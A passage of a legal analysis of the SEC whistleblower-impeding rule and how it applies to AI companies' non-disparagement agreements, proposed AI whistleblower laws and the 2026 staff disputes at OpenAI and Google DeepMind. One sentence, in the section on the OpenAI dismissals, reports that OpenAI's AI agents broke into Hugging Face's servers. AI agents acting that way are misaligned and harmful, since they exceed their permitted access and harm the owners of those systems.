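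Every company in the table settled, so none of them put this question to a judge, but Collectors Coffee did. Gorenstein (2021) set out the SEC's allegations in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee Inc*. Mykalai Kontilai, the company's founder, had taken more than a quarter of the money he raised from investors for his personal use. When some of them confronted him in 2015, he arranged a $50,000 buyback of their shares on condition that they not contact any government body. Two others sued and settled in 2017, promising not to initiate communications with the SEC. When SEC staff got in touch, the investors' lawyer replied that the agreement prevented his clients from speaking voluntarily. Kontilai and the company later sued, alleging that the investors had broken the agreement by talking to the SEC.

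In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee Inc*, the defendants argued that Section 21F protects only employees, so the SEC had no power to apply its rule to agreements with investors. Marrero (2021) rejected this argument in an order of 21 July. He noted that the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information about a violation. Some parts of Section 21F specifically protect employees, but he found nothing to suggest that Congress meant to protect only them. The section is meant to encourage people to report, and obstructing them conflicts with that purpose. He concluded that the rule "falls squarely" within the SEC's authority.

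The defendants also claimed that the rule violated the First Amendment by stopping them from going to court to enforce a contract. Marrero answered that the contract terms were illegal and therefore unenforceable, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to enforce an illegal term. This answer depends on the first one, because the terms were illegal only if the rule that forbade them was valid.

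Marrero found the defendants liable in November and noted that they had also advertised their lawsuit to other investors to discourage further communication with the SEC. Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022) describes the case as the first in which a federal court applied the SEC's whistleblower protections to a company's outside investors.

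Bishop was not persuaded. In *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, a post for his law firm, Allen Matkins, he points out that the statute's ban is addressed to employers ("no employer may"), while the rule says "no person may". The definition that Marrero relied on determines who counts as a whistleblower, not who must not impede whistleblowers or what conduct is forbidden. The definition is also weak support for the rule because it covers an individual who "provides" information to the SEC, and an accountant whose contract has kept her silent has not yet provided any.

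The SEC's better answer is that retaliation is only one subject of Section 21F, whereas Bishop treats the retaliation ban as if it were the whole section. The section also promises awards to individuals, whether or not they work for the company. A rule against contracts that stop people from reporting, or make them give up the award, helps to implement that promise. It would be odd for Congress to pay people for information but let companies pay them first to stay silent. Still, Congress could have written a ban on impeding reports and did not, and a judge who gives that omission more weight could reasonably side with Bishop.

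The SEC has a good claim to authority over award waivers because they interfere directly with the awards that Congress created. Its position is weak on the wording of the rule. The rule forbids impeding a person from "communicating" with SEC staff, and Foot Locker's employees remained free to communicate. A company fighting an award-waiver case might do better to argue about that wording than about the SEC's power to make the rule.

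### What one ruling settles, and what Loper Bright changes

Marrero's decision settled the case between the SEC and Collectors Coffee, but it does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, though they may find his reasoning persuasive. His discussion of authority also ran only a few pages, and no one had presented Bishop's fuller argument to him. Gorenstein, the magistrate judge who first considered the motion, had called the defendants' argument on the point "hopelessly unclear" and assumed that the rule was valid. Marrero wrote that he could have rejected their new arguments for coming too late, but he addressed them anyway.

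Regulatory Oversight says that all the enforcement actions have settled, but it overlooks this case. It is right that no court has yet approved the SEC's broader theory about unenforced clauses. This case didn't test that theory, because Kontilai and his company had sued to enforce their clause.

The law on agency power has changed since 2021. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the ruling that John Doe invoked in his award case. Judges may still consider the agency's view.

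The change does not undo Marrero's ruling, because he found the statute clear and wrote that he therefore did not need Chevron. But the next court may find Section 21F less clear, and the SEC can no longer win simply by showing that its reading is reasonable. Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, predicted after the 2021 order that future challenges were unlikely to succeed, but that prediction is now less secure.

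*Loper Bright* also contains some support for the SEC. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, and it named "appropriate", a word Section 21F uses, as one that can do so. A judge would still have to decide where that discretion ends and whether it covers a ban on impeding reports.

Recent appeals decisions are mixed, and none settles the question directly. *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* (Renshaw, Hacker and Keating, 2026) reports that the Second Circuit, which reviews decisions from Marrero's court, has begun to apply *Loper Bright* in SEC litigation. The D.C. Circuit has upheld SEC rules on share trading since *Loper Bright*, Law360 reported. The court also cited the new standard in the John Doe case, where it left the SEC's definition of "voluntarily" in place. That definition comes from the same set of whistleblower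 rules as Rule 21F-17(a), but the case gives the SEC only limited support, because Rogers did not test the definition against Doe's main argument about the word's meaning, which Doe raised too late.

It may be a long time before a court directly tests the rule. A company facing a $148,000 penalty would probably spend more on lawyers than it could save by winning. A company facing $18 million, as J.P. Morgan did, has more reason to fight, but the SEC has not brought a case of that size over a clause alone since then.

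If a court struck down the rule, the SEC would lose its power to penalise companies for these agreements, but the agreements would not necessarily become enforceable. According to Zuckerman Law's reading of Gorenstein's report, a promise to conceal possible violations of law is void as a matter of public policy, regardless of the SEC's rule. The accountant could raise that defence if her employer sued her for reporting the false sales, but only after she had taken the risk of speaking.

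## Applying the rule to the agreements of AI companies

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees promise not to criticise it. The ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to a Vox passage quoted on Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take away past pay, whereas the accountant in the earlier examples would only miss out on severance.

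Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

On 23 May, within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested that he had known.

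One version of the paperwork, a letter and a release that OpenAI (2024) used for people who resigned that year, is public. The letter gave them 60 days to sign the release to keep their vested equity, but the release became void unless they signed it within seven days. Those who signed promised not to make disparaging statements to "any third party" in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and the promise had no end date. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

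### The complaint to the SEC

One or more whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, their lawyer, Kohn (2024), called the agreements "clear violations" and asked the agency to investigate both the contracts and any misconduct that staff had been too intimidated to report. After the complaint, his firm wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, on 1 July 2024, alleging four defects in the agreements and citing earlier SEC orders for each. OpenAI's status as a private company is no defence, as the SEC found in Monolith.

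The complaint's exhibits do not appear to be public, and they may include agreements with different wording. The resignation release is the best available check on the allegations, and one sentence in its paragraph about lawsuits weakens all of them. In that sentence, OpenAI confirmed that nothing in the release stopped the employee from filing charges with "any state or federal agency" or giving it information. The sentence names only two agencies, which deal with discrimination and labour relations, but its wording covers the SEC. It also lets the employee contact an agency first.

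The letter objects that OpenAI's non-disparagement clause had no exemption for the SEC, and cites Brink's. That case is a loose match because it concerned a confidentiality clause and the damages for breaking it. NeuStar is closer, since its former employees stood to lose nearly all their severance for disparaging the company. But NeuStar's clause expressly barred them from disparaging the company to the SEC, while OpenAI's did not mention the SEC. OpenAI's clause made exceptions for rights that "cannot be waived by agreement" and for obeying the law or an official order. A reader would need legal advice to know what those exceptions cover, much as with BlueLinx's carve-out. The general permission to give information to agencies came nine paragraphs earlier. A researcher with seven days to sign might not find it and apply it to the clause, though a lawyer probably would.

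**Prior consent** is the closest match. KBR's witnesses needed permission from the law department, and OpenAI's former employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer before disclosing any "proprietary information", a term that covered the company's policies and practices. The permission to inform agencies again helps OpenAI, but a carve-out in the release would not change the confidentiality agreement that employees had signed on joining, which the release left "unaffected". If that agreement had no exception of its own, employees still needed permission under it.

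OpenAI's release required former employees to keep its terms secret "now and forever". They could tell only their lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, unless the law required disclosure. J.P. Morgan's clients had agreed to similar secrecy. Such a term can hide a violation, because the agreement is the main evidence that the company broke the rule. However, OpenAI's release allowed people to volunteer information, whereas J.P. Morgan's clients could only answer regulators' questions.

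**Waiver of awards.** The letter cites BlueLinx and four later cases. BlueLinx's employees gave up "any monetary recovery" from a charge they filed. OpenAI's employees gave up recovery if an agency pursued claims "on Employee's behalf", and any further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. The SEC does not sue on a whistleblower's behalf and pays awards itself, so neither of OpenAI's waivers, read carefully, covers an award. Few departing employees would know that, and the SEC might well object to wording that only a specialist would interpret correctly. Still, on the published text, this is the weakest of the four allegations.

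The letter doesn't list one term that looks like a better target. An employee who received an official order to disclose information had to promptly notify OpenAI in writing. An SEC subpoena could be such an order, so the employee might have had to tell the company that the SEC was asking questions. BlueLinx's requirement was stricter, because former employees had to give notice before disclosing anything, but it exposed whistleblowers in the same way.

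On this evidence, the whistleblowers had a reasonable case, but it was less clear than Kohn claimed. The carve-out would have given OpenAI a serious defence that KBR did not have.

### The replies from OpenAI, Congress and the SEC

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded in July that the company had already made "important changes" to its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms. The Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI later said it had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees" in May and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. The word "all" seems to conflict with the exception for mutual agreements that OpenAI had announced in May.

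Five members of the U.S. Senate also wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They asked whether OpenAI would refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and stop using other penalties, such as barring critics from selling their shares in private sales. OpenAI pledged not to enforce the agreements but kept some exceptions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. These replies deal mainly with non-disparagement, only one of the four alleged defects. Later corrections also would not erase a violation, as the KBR and Foot Locker cases show.

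Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, asked more pointed questions on 1 August. He asked for copies of any revised agreements and details of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Even one such request would show that someone at OpenAI thought they needed permission.

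The SEC did not immediately respond when asked about the complaint in July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. None of the settlements described above involves OpenAI, but SEC staff may have looked into the complaint, since the agency generally keeps its investigations confidential.

### A false claim and a lawful danger

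Better drafting could not fix another problem with the complaint. Many people who want to warn about AI are worried about what a model might do, but a hazardous model is not in itself a securities violation. The whistleblowers' lawyers tried to connect AI hazards to securities law by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to use existing law against AI's risks. An executive order cannot expand what Rule 21F-17(a) covers, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

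Two invented cases show when the rule applies. In the first, a lab raising money tells investors that outside experts tested its new model for help with making biological weapons. An engineer knows that the lab cancelled the tests to meet its launch date. Investors may have paid more for their shares because of the false statement, so she has a possible securities violation to report. The rule protects her when she contacts the SEC, even if it turns out that someone had told the investors about the cancellation.

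In the second case, the lab tells investors truthfully that it has skipped the tests and that the model may be dangerous. It then releases the model, which no law forbids. Another engineer thinks the decision could get people killed. The danger may be as great as in the first case, but nobody has misled an investor. The rule does not protect a report about the danger alone, even if she sends it to the SEC.

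Suppose that both engineers signed a contract forbidding them to disclose anything without the lab's consent. The clause breaks the rule at both labs because it would block a report of securities fraud, even if there is no fraud to report and the signer wants to disclose something else. The second engineer can therefore report her lab's use of the clause to the SEC as a possible violation. The SEC could fine the lab and require an exception for reports to the agency. That exception would let her report securities fraud, but she has not seen any. The contract could still stop her from warning the public about the danger she did see.

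In his letter to Altman, Grassley cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May 2024. Whether this was a matter for the SEC would depend on what OpenAI had told its investors about testing.

Kokotajlo's position was closer to the second engineer's. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They were asking for a right to warn the public, which Rule 21F-17(a) could not have given them.

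### What a penalty would cost

Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, an AI company with 1,000 unlawful agreements would pay $1 million, while Kokotajlo alone stood to lose nearly twice that amount. At J.P. Morgan's rate of almost $50,000 per agreement, the same company would pay about $50 million, which would be more likely to get its board's attention. These estimates are illustrative, because the SEC has no fixed formula and the number of people who signed OpenAI's terms is not public.

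A possible $1 million penalty gives a leading AI company little reason to rewrite its contracts. OpenAI changed its terms six days after Vox's first report and before the whistleblowers' letter to Gensler. Bad publicity and angry employees probably had more effect than a penalty the size of Foot Locker's would have.

### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, comes closer to helping the second engineer. It protects certain employees who report safety dangers to the authorities, and it forbids developers to use contracts that prevent those reports. But the danger must meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that could plausibly help someone start an epidemic might qualify, but many serious dangers would not.

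The proposed federal law is broader. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second engineer could therefore report the release of the untested model without identifying a law that the lab had broken.

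The bill covers former employees and contractors, and it bans retaliation both at work and in the terms of "post-employment". Cancelling a former employee's equity because she had gone to a regulator would probably count as retaliation. She could complain to the Labor Department, and could usually sue the company if the department did not decide within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their jobs back, double back pay, and compensation.

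No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. OpenAI's 2024 release covered "whistleblowing" claims under federal and state law and sent disputes to arbitration, but neither term would have been enforceable against a claim under this bill. Unlike Rule 21F-17(a), the bill does not penalise a company merely for using a clause that impedes whistleblowing, and it offers no awards. It protects only reports to federal authorities, Congress or people with authority inside the company, so Kokotajlo would still have had no protection for criticising OpenAI in public.

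The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that urged the health committee to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

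The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed whistleblower protection bills because they fear for their trade secrets. This is a fair concern, because a useful report about a dangerous model may have to explain how the model works, which competitors would want to know. But the federal bill does not protect leaks to competitors or the press. The objection is strongest for reports to Congress, since the bill covers disclosures to any member and sets no rules for keeping them confidential. That would justify adding confidentiality rules, but it is a poor reason to leave out the protections.

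### Company policies and the disputes of 2026

Some companies have made promises of their own. The Information reports that OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic had taken similar steps. But when the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

Rule 21F-17(a) does not require a company to have a whistleblowing policy, but a policy can violate the rule, as Guggenheim's compliance manual did. A good policy may not make up for a contract that impedes whistleblowing, as in the case of D. E. Shaw.

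The rule has little to do with outside safety groups, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. The company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It told reporters that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

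The three gave their own accounts a week later. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that she had received access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

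According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, so an outsider cannot tell which side is right.

Rule 21F-17(a) does not appear to cover these dismissals under either account, because METR is not the SEC and neither side has described a report to the agency. For the same reason, Section 21F's ban on retaliation does not protect the dismissed employees. The proposed federal law would not protect disclosures to METR either, though it would protect an employee fired for raising a serious danger with her managers. The SEC could still examine OpenAI's policy on sensitive information if its wording stopped staff from contacting the agency.

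In November, Google DeepMind staff in London objected to a non-disparagement clause that many had signed as a condition of employment, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The clause continues to apply after they leave. Staff petitioned Google to remove it, and the company said it did not plan to enforce it against former employees. Google has begun dropping the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

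The SEC has penalised clauses that nobody enforced, so it would give little weight to Google's promise. One employee similarly said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". The rule could cover the old contracts if they contain no exception for reports to the SEC. Google's American parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so its staff could have securities violations to report. It is less certain that the SEC could apply the rule to employment contracts made in Britain, and KBR had to contact only signers in the United States. Even if the SEC acted, it could free the researchers to talk to the agency but not to the public, as they are asking to do.
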